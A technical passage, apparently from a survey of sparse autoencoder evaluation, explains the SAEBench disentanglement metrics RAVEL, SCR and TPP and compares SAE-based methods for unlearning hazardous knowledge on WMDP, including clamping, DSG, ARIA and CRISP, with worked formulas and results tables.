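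Goodfire sells interpretability services and Rakuten was its customer, so both had an interest in a good result. The test data are customers' messages, which makes the results hard to replicate independently. The most quotable figures also have little to do with SAEs. Goodfire reports that its probe costs 10 to 500 times less than using a large language model as a judge (15 to 500 times in its sales material), but it says the saving also applies to ordinary probes. The rise in F1 from 51 to 96 percent compares the SAE probe with prompting Llama 3.1 8B.

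Goodfire did include a strong baseline by training DeBERTa, a much smaller language model than Llama 3.1 8B, directly on the task. It reported the results even though they weakened the case for its own method. DeBERTa matched the SAE probes when a prediction had to mark exactly the right tokens and beat them when half the tokens were enough. Goodfire's remaining argument for probes is flexibility, because once the Llama model is running, a company can add a probe for another kind of data with almost no extra computation and without disturbing the existing ones. Ordinary probes are equally flexible, so the case for the SAE depends on how much better its probes handled the real messages.

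## Separating one concept from another

Disentanglement means that an SAE keeps different concepts in different latents. Without it, nobody could remove or change the information about French, for example, and leave the rest of the activation alone. An accurate probe for French doesn't test for this, because it shows only that the latents carry information about French. Three of SAEBench's evaluations measure disentanglement by editing latents and observing what changes: RAVEL, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP).

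### Completeness and isolation

Karvonen and colleagues divide disentanglement into completeness, where a small group of latents carries a whole concept, and isolation, where those latents carry nothing else.

An SAE might have three latents related to gender in professional biographies. One fires on female pronouns and another on women's first names. The third fires on nurses, but its decoder direction also contains some of the "female" direction because most nurses in the training text were women. Ablating only the pronoun and name latents would leave part of the gender signal in place. Ablating the nurse latent too would remove the rest, but it would also damage the information about profession.

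Zeroing a group of latents tests whether the group is complete, and it is a harder test than steering them. Suppose ten latents each contribute 1 unit towards "female", and a probe predicts "female" when the total exceeds 5. Zeroing three of them leaves 7 units, so the prediction stays the same. Steering just one latent so that it contributes −10 brings the total down to −1 and changes the prediction, even though the other nine still carry the concept. Because zeroing a latent removes only its own contribution, zeroing removes a concept only if the researcher has found nearly all the latents involved. Karvonen and colleagues chose zeroing for SCR and TPP for this reason.

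The researchers add the SAE's reconstruction error back after the ablation, so any part of the concept that the SAE failed to encode remains, however many latents they ablate. An SAE that encodes gender poorly may therefore look incomplete even if they set every gender-related latent to zero.

### RAVEL: placing Paris in Japan

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset for comparing SAEs and other methods of finding concepts inside language models. It covers five types of entity, such as cities and Nobel laureates, each with at least four attributes. SAEBench uses the country, continent and language of cities, and the birth country, field and gender of Nobel laureates.

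The test transplants latent values from one entity to another. To make the model place Paris in Japan while its language stays French, researchers proceed as follows:

1. They run the model on "Paris is in the country of" and on a sentence about Tokyo, and encode the activations at the two city names with the SAE.
2. They replace some of the latent values for Paris with those for Tokyo.
3. They decode the result, put it back into the residual stream at "Paris", and check whether the model continues with "Japan".
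4. They make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak" and check whether the model still continues with "French".

The difficult part is choosing which latents to replace. SAEBench follows an earlier study of GPT-2 in learning a mask, which gives each latent $i$ an adjustable number $m_i$. The new value of the latent is a mixture of its values for the two cities:

$$z_i = (1 - s_i)\, z_i^{\text{Paris}} + s_i\, z_i^{\text{Tokyo}}, \qquad s_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m_i/T}}$$

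Training gradually lowers the temperature $T$ from 1 to 0.0001, which pushes each $s_i$ towards 0 or 1. A latent with $m_i$ = −0.5 takes 38 percent of its value from Tokyo when $T$ is 1, but less than 1 percent when $T$ is 0.1. By the end of training, the mask either replaces a latent's value or leaves it alone. Karvonen and colleagues train the mask on 7,000 examples, half for changing the chosen attribute and half for keeping the others, and test it on another 3,000.

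The cause score is the share of prompts about the chosen attribute on which the model gives the new answer. The isolation score is the share of prompts about the other attributes on which it keeps the old one. The disentangle score is their average:

$$\text{disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{cause} + \text{isolation})$$

If the edit changes the country on 80 percent of prompts and preserves the language on 70 percent and the continent on 60 percent, the cause score is 0.80, the isolation score is 0.65, and the disentangle score is 0.725.

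An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5 on this scale, because its cause score is about 0 and its isolation score is 1, provided that the model knows the facts. Karvonen and colleagues obtained 0.87 with a supervised method called distributed alignment search (DAS). Instead of using an SAE, DAS learns from labelled examples how to rotate the activation so that a few of the new coordinates carry the chosen attribute. The useful range is therefore about 0.5 to 0.87, and an SAE with a score of 0.70 is a little over halfway up it. The upper figure is one method's best result, not a proven limit. DAS also had more trainable parameters than the mask and trained for ten passes over the data, compared with two for the mask.

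Unlike SCR and TPP, RAVEL in SAEBench leaves out the reconstruction error. Adding it back often lowered the disentangle score by about 0.02, perhaps because the error still contained some information about the original city. Without it, an SAE can also score lower because it reconstructs badly, since the model may fail to output that Parisians speak French even before anyone edits a latent.

### Early results on Llama 2 and GPT-2

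The first SAE results on RAVEL were poor. Huang and colleagues tested eight ways of editing Llama2-7B and reported the best layer for each. The SAE's average disentangle score was 48.6 percent on cities and other entities not seen in training, and 46.8 percent on unseen prompts. Both are slightly below the score that an unedited model would get by definition. A version of DAS trained for both cause and isolation scored 60.1 and 65.6 percent on the same tests, and replacing the whole activation scored about 40 percent on both.

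The SAE that Huang and colleagues used was weak by later standards, with 16,384 latents and training data of only 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity. They also chose its latents with a linear classifier instead of a mask trained on the edits. A latent can help a classifier recognize a country even if the model doesn't use that latent to answer questions about the country.

*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) used a learned mask to test four public SAEs. GPT-2 small answers few geography questions correctly, so the test covered only 40 cities with one-token names and two attributes, country and continent. Distributed alignment search (DAS) scored about 95 percent in the early layers, showing that the two attributes were largely separable in the model. A mask over ordinary neurons scored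 about 70 percent. The best SAE, a TopK model from OpenAI, only matched the neurons, and the other three did worse.

The 70 percent score for neurons overstates how well they separate the two concepts. At layer 1, the mask for "country" replaced 89 percent of the neurons, which was close to replacing Paris with Tokyo outright. The country then changed on 96 percent of prompts, but the continent stayed the same on only 46 percent, and some of those cases were probably pairs of cities on the same continent. The OpenAI SAE had similar results, changing the country on 95 percent of prompts and preserving the continent on 51 percent.

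Reconstruction error caused part of the SAEs' poor performance. At layer 1, just passing the activation through one of the SAEs reduced the share of previously answered questions that GPT-2 could still answer to about 1 percent. With the OpenAI SAE, the share was 95 percent. These SAEs and GPT-2 are now of historical interest, but the experiment shows why a disentangle score should be reported with its two components. An SAE can score 0.70 by changing nearly everything, by changing little, or by separating the attributes moderately well.

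### SHIFT: removing gender by hand

SCR grew out of a method for correcting a classifier. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse was female. The labels therefore fit either task, recognizing profession or recognizing gender. On balanced data, which also included female professors and male nurses, the classifier's output matched profession 61.9 percent of the time and gender 87.4 percent of the time, so it had mostly learned gender.

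Their remedy was SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They identified the 67 latents that most affected the classifier's answers and examined the texts that activated each one and the words it promoted. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted language associated with women, and set these 55 to zero.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender |
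|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining on the same biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% |
| After ablating 55 latents chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% |
| After ablating 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% |

A gender accuracy near 50 percent means that the classifier no longer relies on gender. Choosing latents by human judgement worked as well on average as choosing them with labels, and retraining then raised the classifier's performance to that of one trained without biased data. The researchers could not do the same with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

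SHIFT is attractive because it needs no examples that break the correlation between gender and profession. In principle, users don't even need to know beforehand that gender is the problem. The experiment doesn't fully test this second advantage, because the people who judged the latents had built the biased dataset. It also covers only one pair of professions and one tiny model, Pythia-70M.

### SCR: automating the correction

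A person cannot inspect dozens of latents for each of 200 SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, therefore turned SHIFT into an automatic score. They trained a second probe to detect the unwanted signal, such as gender, and ranked the latents by how much each contributes to it:

$$I_j = (d_j \cdot p)\,(\bar{z}_j^{\,+} - \bar{z}_j^{\,-})$$

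Here $d_j$ is the latent's decoder direction and $p$ is the probe's weight vector. The terms in the second bracket are the latent's average values on texts with and without the concept. A latent ranks high only if it points along the probe's direction and fires differently on the two kinds of text. If $d_j \cdot p$ is 0.5 and the averages are 6 and 2, the contribution is 2. If another latent points more closely along the probe, with $d_j \cdot p$ at 0.9, but its averages are 3.0 and 2.9, it contributes only 0.09.

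SAEBench zeroes the $n$ latents with the largest contributions, positive or negative, and measures how well the biased classifier then predicts the intended label on balanced data. The score compares the improvement with the largest one available:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy before the ablation, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended label. If ablation raises the accuracy from 0.60 to 0.75 and the directly trained probe reaches 0.95, the score is 0.15 / 0.35 = 0.43. The SAE ablation has then recovered 43 percent of the accuracy lost to the biased training data. A negative score means the ablation made the classifier worse at its intended task.

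The score depends on whether the ablated latents capture all of the gender signal and nothing about profession. If they carry only part of the gender signal, the classifier keeps using the rest. If they also carry information about profession, ablating them removes information the classifier needs. Both problems keep accuracy low, so a low score isn't enough to tell them apart.

Karvonen and colleagues average the SCR score over eight pairs of classes. Four are pairs of professions, with gender as the correlated signal, and four are pairs of Amazon product categories, with positive or negative sentiment as the signal. Biased probes on Pythia-70M relied mostly on gender, but those on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession. In the 2024 experiments on Gemma, the researchers therefore ablated the profession signal to improve gender classification, although SCR is usually described as removing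 gender bias.

The balanced set limits how accurate a classifier can be on profession and gender at once. Half the people in it are male professors or female nurses, who fit the biased pattern, and a good classifier gets both their profession and their gender right. For a female professor or a male nurse, any answer that is right about one is wrong about the other. The two accuracies therefore average at most 0.75, and a classifier that is already near that limit can improve much on one only by getting worse on the other. For professors and nurses on Gemma-2-2B, the best result from any SAE raised the accuracy on gender from 0.64 to 0.83, and the accuracy on profession fell from 0.86 to 0.65.

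If the probe barely uses the unwanted signal, removing that signal has little effect and all SAEs score about the same. How much the probe uses each signal depends on how it was trained. On Gemma-2-2B, a large batch size produced probes with less than 55 percent accuracy on gender, and a high learning rate made the bias vary in both strength and direction. SCR scores are therefore comparable only between SAEs tested with the same model and probe settings.

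### TPP: damaging one probe and sparing the rest

SCR needs texts with two labels that can be made to coincide, which few datasets have. TPP needs only texts sorted into several classes. Researchers train one probe for each class, ablate the latents that contribute most to one of the probes, and measure the accuracy of all of them. They repeat this for every class. The score is the average drop in accuracy for the targeted class minus the average drop for the others:

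$$\text{TPP} = \underset{i}{\text{mean}}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) \;-\; \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

$A_j$ is the accuracy of the probe for class $j$ before any ablation, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after ablating the latents for class $i$. An example with three professions might produce these drops:

| Latents ablated for | Drop for accountants | Drop for attorneys | Drop for dentists |
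|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Attorneys | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Dentists | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

The intended drops on the diagonal average 0.20 and the six unintended ones average 0.03, so the score is the difference, 0.17. Even perfect latents could not bring the score near 1. If half the test texts belong to the class, a probe with no information left is still right half the time, so a probe that starts at 0.95 accuracy can lose only about 0.45.

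Karvonen and colleagues print the formula with the opposite sign. They subtract the original accuracy from the accuracy after ablation, which would give −0.17 here and make the lowest score the best. But they describe a high score as good in their text, and this matches the output of SAEBench's code, which reports both drops as positive numbers and subtracts the unintended drop from the intended one.

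That output also contains more information than the final score. Two Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, one at layer 12 and one at layer 24, both score 0.093 with two latents ablated per class. At layer 12, the intended and unintended drops are 0.141 and 0.048. At layer 24, they are 0.109 and 0.016, so ablation there removed less of the target concept but also affected other concepts less. With five latents per class, the scores differ: 0.107 at layer 12 and 0.167 at layer 24. Comparisons of SAEs on TPP should therefore include both drops and more than one number of latents.

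An untrained ReLU SAE also did relatively well on TPP in the 2024 experiments when latents were chosen by contribution alone, as they are in SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the SAE's L0 of about 9,000, almost four times the number of dimensions in the activation. With so many active latents pointing in random directions, some will happen to align with any given probe, and ablating those would hurt that probe more than the others.

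In a stricter version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each selected latent's strongest examples and discarded latents unrelated to the concepts. Scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.88 for TPP and 0.81 for SCR, so the unfiltered version is a fair substitute when comparing trained SAEs. Claude sometimes wrongly rejected latents that were related to a concept, and its agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession.

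### What each score stands for in practice

RAVEL is the closest of the three to a real editing task. Someone who corrects a model's answer about where a company is headquartered wants its answers about the founder to stay the same. But learning the mask takes thousands of labelled examples, and anyone who has them can apply DAS directly to the activations and probably get a better edit. A good RAVEL score still shows that an SAE trained without labels has divided the activation in roughly the way a supervised method would.

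SCR's task is to remove a bias from a classifier. It automates SHIFT, which was useful because it let people without labels for the unwanted signal find it by reading latents. SCR loses that advantage because it uses such labels to choose the latents. Someone with those labels could instead train the classifier on balanced data or erase gender from the activations with an established supervised technique. Karvonen and colleagues list several such techniques and say they are not trying to improve on them. SCR is best understood as an estimate of how well SHIFT could work with a given SAE if a person chose latents well, and it does not test whether a person would choose well.

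The closest practical use for TPP is a filter that suppresses one topic and leaves neighbouring topics alone, but the match is loose because such a filter would have to change what the language model writes. TPP and SCR apply a probe to the edited activation at the SAE's own layer and don't run the rest of the model. This makes them fast, at two and six minutes per SAE, but a high score shows only that the latents are well separated as measured by a linear probe. Later layers might use the activation differently. RAVEL runs the rest of the model and checks its answers, which makes it much slower.

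Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP at all because of concerns about their reliability, which a later section examines along with RAVEL's results on control SAEs. Even if these scores were perfectly repeatable, concepts spread over many latents and concepts that really do go together would still be difficult cases.

### A concept spread over many latents

Suppose two SAEs both isolate gender perfectly, one in 15 latents and the other in 60 that contribute equally. SAEBench's main results for SCR and TPP come from ablating 20 latents. This removes all of the gender signal from the first SAE but only a third of it from the second, which will score much lower.

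Whether an SAE that needs 60 latents to capture a concept deserves a lower score than one that needs 15 depends on the use. Karvonen and colleagues chose 20 as a practical number for a person to examine, and 60 latents are worse than 15 for that purpose. But a program that edits activations can zero 60 latents as easily as 15. The ranking of SAE designs stayed about the same with anywhere from 5 to 50 ablated latents but did not hold at 500, so the results support conclusions only about small groups of latents.

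In the 2024 experiments, the team raised the number of ablated latents until the scores of different SAEs differed significantly, and larger models needed more latents. They acknowledged that nobody knows how many latents a good SAE should have for a concept. Choosing the number this way ensures that SAEs get different scores, but not that the higher-scoring SAE is better.

Even an ideal SAE may not capture a whole concept in a small group of latents. A biography reveals gender through pronouns, first names, titles and the names of women's colleges. If the language model represents each of these as a separate feature, an SAE that found the true features would have a latent for each, and "gender" would be a human label for the collection. An SAE with one broad latent for "female" would then do better on SCR but describe the model less accurately. This may partly explain why Matryoshka SAEs,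 which favour broad latents, scored highest on SCR.

RAVEL penalizes a concept less for being spread across many latents, because the mask can select as many as are useful. In Chaudhary and Geiger's experiment with the OpenAI SAE at layer 1, the mask for "country" replaced about 70 percent of the active latents. RAVEL therefore tests isolation well, but it provides little evidence about whether a person could find and understand the relevant latents.

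### Concepts that belong together

Expecting an SAE to change one concept without changing another is reasonable only if the language model itself represents the two separately. RAVEL rewards an edit that changes Paris's country to Japan but leaves its continent as Europe, even though Japan is not in Europe. If a model infers the continent from the country, an accurate edit to the country should change both, and the SAE will lose points for representing the model correctly.

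Huang and colleagues note that some attributes may be inseparable in a given model, and that finding such a pair would be a discovery about how the model stores knowledge. In Llama2-7B, country and language were among the hardest attributes to separate, as were latitude and longitude. All five of their supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty came from the model rather than the methods. Language and continent could be separated. The standard example of changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language French is therefore one of the harder edits in the dataset.

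The supervised ceiling helps to distinguish the two explanations. If DAS can separate a pair of attributes and an SAE cannot, the SAE is the cause of the failure. If neither can, the model may not separate them. This comparison requires a ceiling for each pair, but the 0.87 in SAEBench is an average over all the attributes. With a ceiling for each pair, an SAE's low score on country and language would count against it only to the extent that DAS scored higher on the same pair.

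SCR's upper limit is set by a directly trained probe, which measures how well profession can be read from the activation, but not how well gender can be removed from it. If the model's direction for "nurse" overlaps with its direction for "female", no set of latents could remove all of the gender signal and leave profession untouched, so even an ideal SAE would score below 1. Erasing gender with a supervised method and measuring the same classifier again would give a fairer upper limit.

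TPP has no ceiling, and some of the classes in SAEBench naturally overlap. One set of product categories includes both "Electronics" and "Cell Phones and Accessories". A latent for batteries or chargers is relevant to both, so ablating it for one should also hurt classification of the other, which TPP counts as poor isolation. An SAE could avoid the penalty by having one latent for batteries in phone reviews and another for batteries in other reviews. This would fit the product categories better but split a single concept in two.

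## Removing knowledge from a model

Unlearning means removing a trained language model's knowledge of one subject while keeping the rest. A developer might use it to erase private data or dangerous technical knowledge. SAEBench groups unlearning with RAVEL, SCR and TPP as a test of disentanglement.

Researchers measure unlearning as a trade-off between lowering a model's accuracy on the target subject and preserving its accuracy on everything else. Most SAE studies measure accuracy on the target subject with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They measure accuracy on everything else with MMLU, which covers ordinary academic subjects.

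### Lost knowledge and suppressed knowledge

A multiple-choice test cannot distinguish removed knowledge, which nobody could recover from the model, from suppressed knowledge, which the model still holds but does not use in its answers. The model gets the questions wrong in both cases. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) warn in *Neuralyzing the Trace* that a trace inside the model may remain recoverable through other prompts or light retraining.

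On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing should get about 25 percent by guessing. A score far below that means the model is either avoiding answers it can still recognize or failing to give valid answers, not that it has forgotten more.

Scores above 25 percent can mislead too. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) found that the longest option was correct in 42 percent of the WMDP biology questions. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only questions that the original model got right in all 24 orders of the options. The chat version of Gemma 2B, the predecessor of Gemma-2-2B, answered 560 of the 1,273 questions correctly, but only 172 passed this filter. On 39 of those 172, the model still chose the right option in every order when the researchers left the question out of the prompt, so the filter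 keeps some questions whose options give the answer away.

### Clamping latents to negative values

Farrell, Lau and Conmy made the first detailed attempt at unlearning with SAEs. Their procedure has four steps:

1. They run the SAE on texts about the target subject and on Wikipedia text, and count how often each latent fires on each.
2. They discard latents that fire on more than a set share of the Wikipedia tokens, such as 1 percent.
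3. From the rest, they keep the 10 to 50 latents that fire most often on the target texts.
4. Whenever one of these latents fires, they set it to a fixed negative value, $-c$. They leave it alone where it is silent.

If latent $j$ has the value $z_j$ and the decoder direction $d_j$, the edit changes the activation $x$ to:

$$x' = x - (z_j + c)\,d_j$$

If a latent has the value 5, ablating it subtracts 5 units of its direction from the activation. Clamping it to −20 subtracts 25 units, which leaves the activation with a large component in the opposite direction.

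Farrell and colleagues had to set a latent to a negative value to change the model's answer. The latent, in Gemma 2B, fired on text about evolution and natural selection, and they tested it on a question about a related topic. When they set it to zero, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. That probability began to fall when the latent was set to around −10. At −20, the model chose a particular wrong answer with a probability above 0.99. Its accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions had not dropped even at −30. A model without the relevant knowledge should be unsure, so this confident error looks more like a disturbed computation than a gap in knowledge.

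Farrell and colleagues then edited many latents at once in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, using a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3. They compared the results with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model's weights to push activations on target texts towards a random direction while keeping activations on ordinary text nearly unchanged. The two methods lowered WMDP accuracy by similar amounts. The SAE method reduced accuracy more on unrelated MMLU questions but raised the prediction loss on web text less. They concluded that either SAEs or the way of editing them would have to improve a lot.

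RMU's low scores also need careful interpretation, because part of the drop came from a change in how the model answered. After RMU, Gemma 2B answered "A" on 62 percent of questions, compared with 25 percent before.

A control experiment tested whether the latents' directions mattered. The researchers used the selected latents to determine when to intervene, but pushed the activation along the decoder directions of random latents. In Gemma-2-2B, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage than using the selected latents' own directions. In the older Gemma 2B, it worked just as well. In that model, the SAE had served to detect biology, and a large push in an arbitrary direction was enough to remove the knowledge. A good unlearning result therefore does not prove that an SAE's decoder has isolated a subject.

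### How SAEBench scores unlearning

Karvonen and colleagues turn this procedure into a score for a single SAE. They test all 16 combinations of two limits on how often a selected latent may fire on ordinary text (0.1 and 1 percent of tokens), two numbers of latents (10 and 20) and four clamp strengths (25, 50, 100 and 200). They measure accuracy only on questions that the original model gets right in every order of the answer choices, so MMLU and WMDP accuracy both start at 1. The score is the lowest WMDP accuracy among the settings that keep MMLU accuracy above 0.99.

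Suppose three settings give WMDP accuracies of 0.85, 0.72 and 0.40, with MMLU accuracies of 0.997, 0.993 and 0.96. The result for this SAE is 0.72, because the third setting lowers MMLU accuracy too much to be permitted. SAEBench reports the score so that higher is better, and a score near zero means that no permitted setting removed much knowledge.

Trying several settings is reasonable, since typical latent values differ between SAEs and no single clamp strength suits them all. But choosing the best setting and scoring it on the same questions makes the score optimistic. With about 520 questions and a true accuracy of 0.70, the sampling error is about 0.02. If 16 settings were all equally good and their errors independent, the lowest result would average about 0.665. The real bias is smaller because the settings are tested on the same questions, but it still favours an SAE with many permitted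 settings over one with few.

The MMLU cutoff also adds noise, because whether an SAE's strongest setting counts can depend on a single question. Farrell and colleagues had 300 filtered MMLU questions for Gemma-2-2B, so a setting that gets two wrong passes and one that gets three wrong fails.

The MMLU questions also come from US history, geography, computer science and human aging. None of these subjects is close to the dangerous biology being removed, so an SAE that made the model forget harmless biology too would lose few points, if any.

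In some comparisons, the choice of layer affects scores more than the quality of the SAE does. Gemma Scope SAEs of every width scored near zero at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, and earlier layers did best. This is probably because, by the later layers, the model has already retrieved the relevant facts and moved them to the last token, where it chooses an answer letter. The absorption test had a similar problem with spelling. If so, a low score at a late layer isn't evidence against the SAE, and only scores from the same layer can be compared.

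The evidence is also narrow. A test of forgetting only works if the model knew the subject to begin with, and Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B did well enough on only one of the existing test sets. The score therefore depends on a few latents for one subject in one small model. Larger models would allow more tests, and *LLM Neurosurgeon*, by Zhou, Patil and colleagues, applies SAE-based topic removal to Gemma 2 9B.

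The score is also little help in choosing between SAE designs. ReLU SAEs trailed the other designs on five of the eight evaluations but did about as well on unlearning. One reason may be that negative clamping, like other steering, is a weaker test than ablation. Chanin's audit of SAEBench did not include the unlearning score, so its repeatability is also unknown.

### Intervening only on relevant prompts

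In 2025, several researchers argued that the problem was the editing, not the SAEs. A biology latent sometimes fires on a stray word in a history question, and clamping it then damages an answer unrelated to the target. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) argues for conditional clamping. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), which first checks whether the whole prompt concerns the target.

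DSG selects latents whose average squared value is much higher on target texts than on ordinary ones. For each prompt $x$, it then calculates the share of tokens on which at least one of these latents fires:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{number of tokens with a selected latent active}}{\text{number of tokens in } x}$$

The threshold is usually the value that only 5 percent of ordinary texts exceed. If that value is 0.20, DSG clamps all the selected latents on every token of a prompt with $\rho$ = 0.35. It does not intervene on a prompt with $\rho$ = 0.05, even if a selected latent fires on a few words.

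Muhamed and colleagues compared DSG with six other methods on the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. For each method, they considered only the settings that kept at least 99 percent of the original MMLU accuracy, and reported the one with the lowest WMDP accuracy.

| Method | What it changes | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | Weights | 99.4% | 99.4% |
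| Selective synaptic dampening | Weights | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Negative preference optimization | Weights | 98.0% | 99.4% |
| SCRUB | Weights | 95.0% | 99.4% |
| Clamping as in Farrell and colleagues | Latents | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | Weights | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| DSG | Latents | 29.6% | 99.3% |

DSG came close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The weakest results in the table are partly due to the MMLU limit. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the target texts, can remove a great deal of knowledge when damage to the model isn't limited. In a separate test on news articles, it reduced knowledge of the target articles from 29.5 to 0, but also reduced knowledge of the other articles from 26.8 to 0.1. DSG reduced knowledge of the target articles to 0.4 and knowledge of the others only to 25.7. DSG was less effective against word-for-word recall, which fell from 21.2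 to 11.8.

DSG used a Gemma Scope SAE with the same width and layer as the one in the 2024 experiments. Without the prompt-level gate, strong clamping again lowered MMLU accuracy. How an SAE is used can therefore determine whether it performs worse or better than RMU at unlearning. SAEBench still scores SAEs with the older procedure, and nobody has shown that its ranking would hold with a gate.

In another test, Muhamed and colleagues chose latents by their descriptions instead of using target texts. They searched Neuronpedia for latents related to biology and clamped the 20 most relevant. This still beat RMU and the 2024 method, which is unusually direct evidence that latent descriptions can be useful in practice. However, the researchers chose the threshold by trying several values. The best was 60 percent of tokens for biology and 20 percent for cybersecurity, and someone without test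 questions would not know which to use.

### Detection without removal

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, leave the latents unedited. Their method, ARIA, trains a linear classifier on the latents to recognize when the model is writing about the target, then makes the model answer "I don't know". They tested it on WMDP's cybersecurity questions with two small models, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 1B. Accuracy fell to 0 percent on both, while four methods that change the weights left it between 25 and 33 percent.

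The real gap is much smaller than it looks. The two models had scored only 33 and 32 percent to begin with, so there was little measurable knowledge to remove. On Gemma 3 1B, all four rival methods ended between 25 and 27 percent, about what guessing would give. ARIA scored 0 because the model answered "I don't know", which is never one of the options. ARIA's smaller effect on MMLU is a more meaningful advantage. Accuracy on Gemma fell by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for RMU and 7.5 to 12.9 for the others.

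Another benchmark, TOFU, contains questions about invented authors. It compares the edited model with one that was never trained on the target authors, using a statistical test in which a higher value means a closer match. ARIA scored 0.01 percent, while the other methods scored 1.4 to 3.7 percent. A model that refuses to answer is easy to distinguish from one that never learned the facts.

Li and colleagues traced some of ARIA's false alarms to a latent that activated on assertive openings such as "The correct answer is". The target texts were full of these openings, so the classifier had partly learned to detect a style of answering. The SAE revealed this fault, much as SAE latents had revealed flawed datasets in the probing studies.

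Neither DSG's nor ARIA's main comparison includes a gate that uses an ordinary probe on the raw activations. Ordinary probes usually matched or beat SAE probes at detecting known concepts, so such a gate might work as well as one that uses an SAE. Until someone runs this comparison, the results support intervening selectively more than they support using SAEs to do it.

### Narrow targets

Removing a model's knowledge of a whole subject, such as biology, is easier than removing its knowledge of one person, whose data a company may have to delete on request. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji tested the removal of knowledge about individuals on TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors, using three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Standard SAEs did poorly, and using their latents to remove knowledge about the target authors also removed much of what the model knew about others.

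Their explanation starts from the reconstruction loss. Suppose an activation is a sum of uncorrelated concepts, where concept $j$ has an average squared size of $E_j$ and the SAE captures a share $C_j$ of it. The loss is then:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \sum_j E_j\,(1 - C_j)$$

In one of the models, the three main directions of the background had about 329 times the energy of the three main directions left in the target activations after the background was removed. At that ratio, capturing one more percent of the background lowers the loss 3.29 times as much as capturing the whole target. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations very well without a latent for the person in question.

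Zehavi and colleagues trained an SAE called SCALPEL with an extra loss term that rewards latents for responding to many paraphrases about one author and not to other text. On average, its five most selective latents for an author were 24.5 times as active on text about that author as on background text, compared with 1.9 times for a standard SAE. SCALPEL achieved a much better trade-off than the standard SAE between removing the target knowledge and preserving the rest, and was competitive with the fine-tuning methods RMU and Gradient Difference. However, it needs the target texts during training, so its results don't show that general-purpose SAEs like those in SAEBench are good at removing knowledge.

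### Changing the weights

None of these SAE methods change the model's weights, so the knowledge remains in the model. This may be acceptable when a company runs the model itself and controls the intervention, but the methods do not help when the weights are public, because a user can run the model without the SAE.

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, therefore use SAEs only to guide fine-tuning. They find latents that are more active on target texts than on related harmless ones. They then train small additions to the weights so that these latents stay quiet on target texts, while activations on harmless texts change as little as possible. The finished model runs without the SAE. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B on biology include accuracy on school and college biology, which is a stricter check for side effects than SAEBench's unrelated subjects:

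| Method | WMDP biology | Harmless biology | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% |
| ELM (fine-tuning) | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% |
| RMU (fine-tuning) | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% |

On Gemma-2-2B, RMU removed slightly more of the targeted knowledge than CRISP but also removed more harmless biology knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues combine accuracy and the quality of the model's writing into an overall score, and CRISP scored higher than both rivals in every test. But for Gemma-2-2B on cybersecurity, the unmodified model scored 52.6 and CRISP 49.0. The overall score is a poor guide to whether unlearning was worthwhile, because it can rank an unmodified model above every unlearning method.

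Further training gives some indication of whether removal lasts. Muhamed and colleagues found that DSG's protection weakened gradually when they retrained the model on the target subject, but held up better than RMU's. Li and colleagues report that almost none of the knowledge came back with ARIA. In both cases the SAE was still intervening during the test, so the results show how durable the suppression was, not whether the knowledge was gone.

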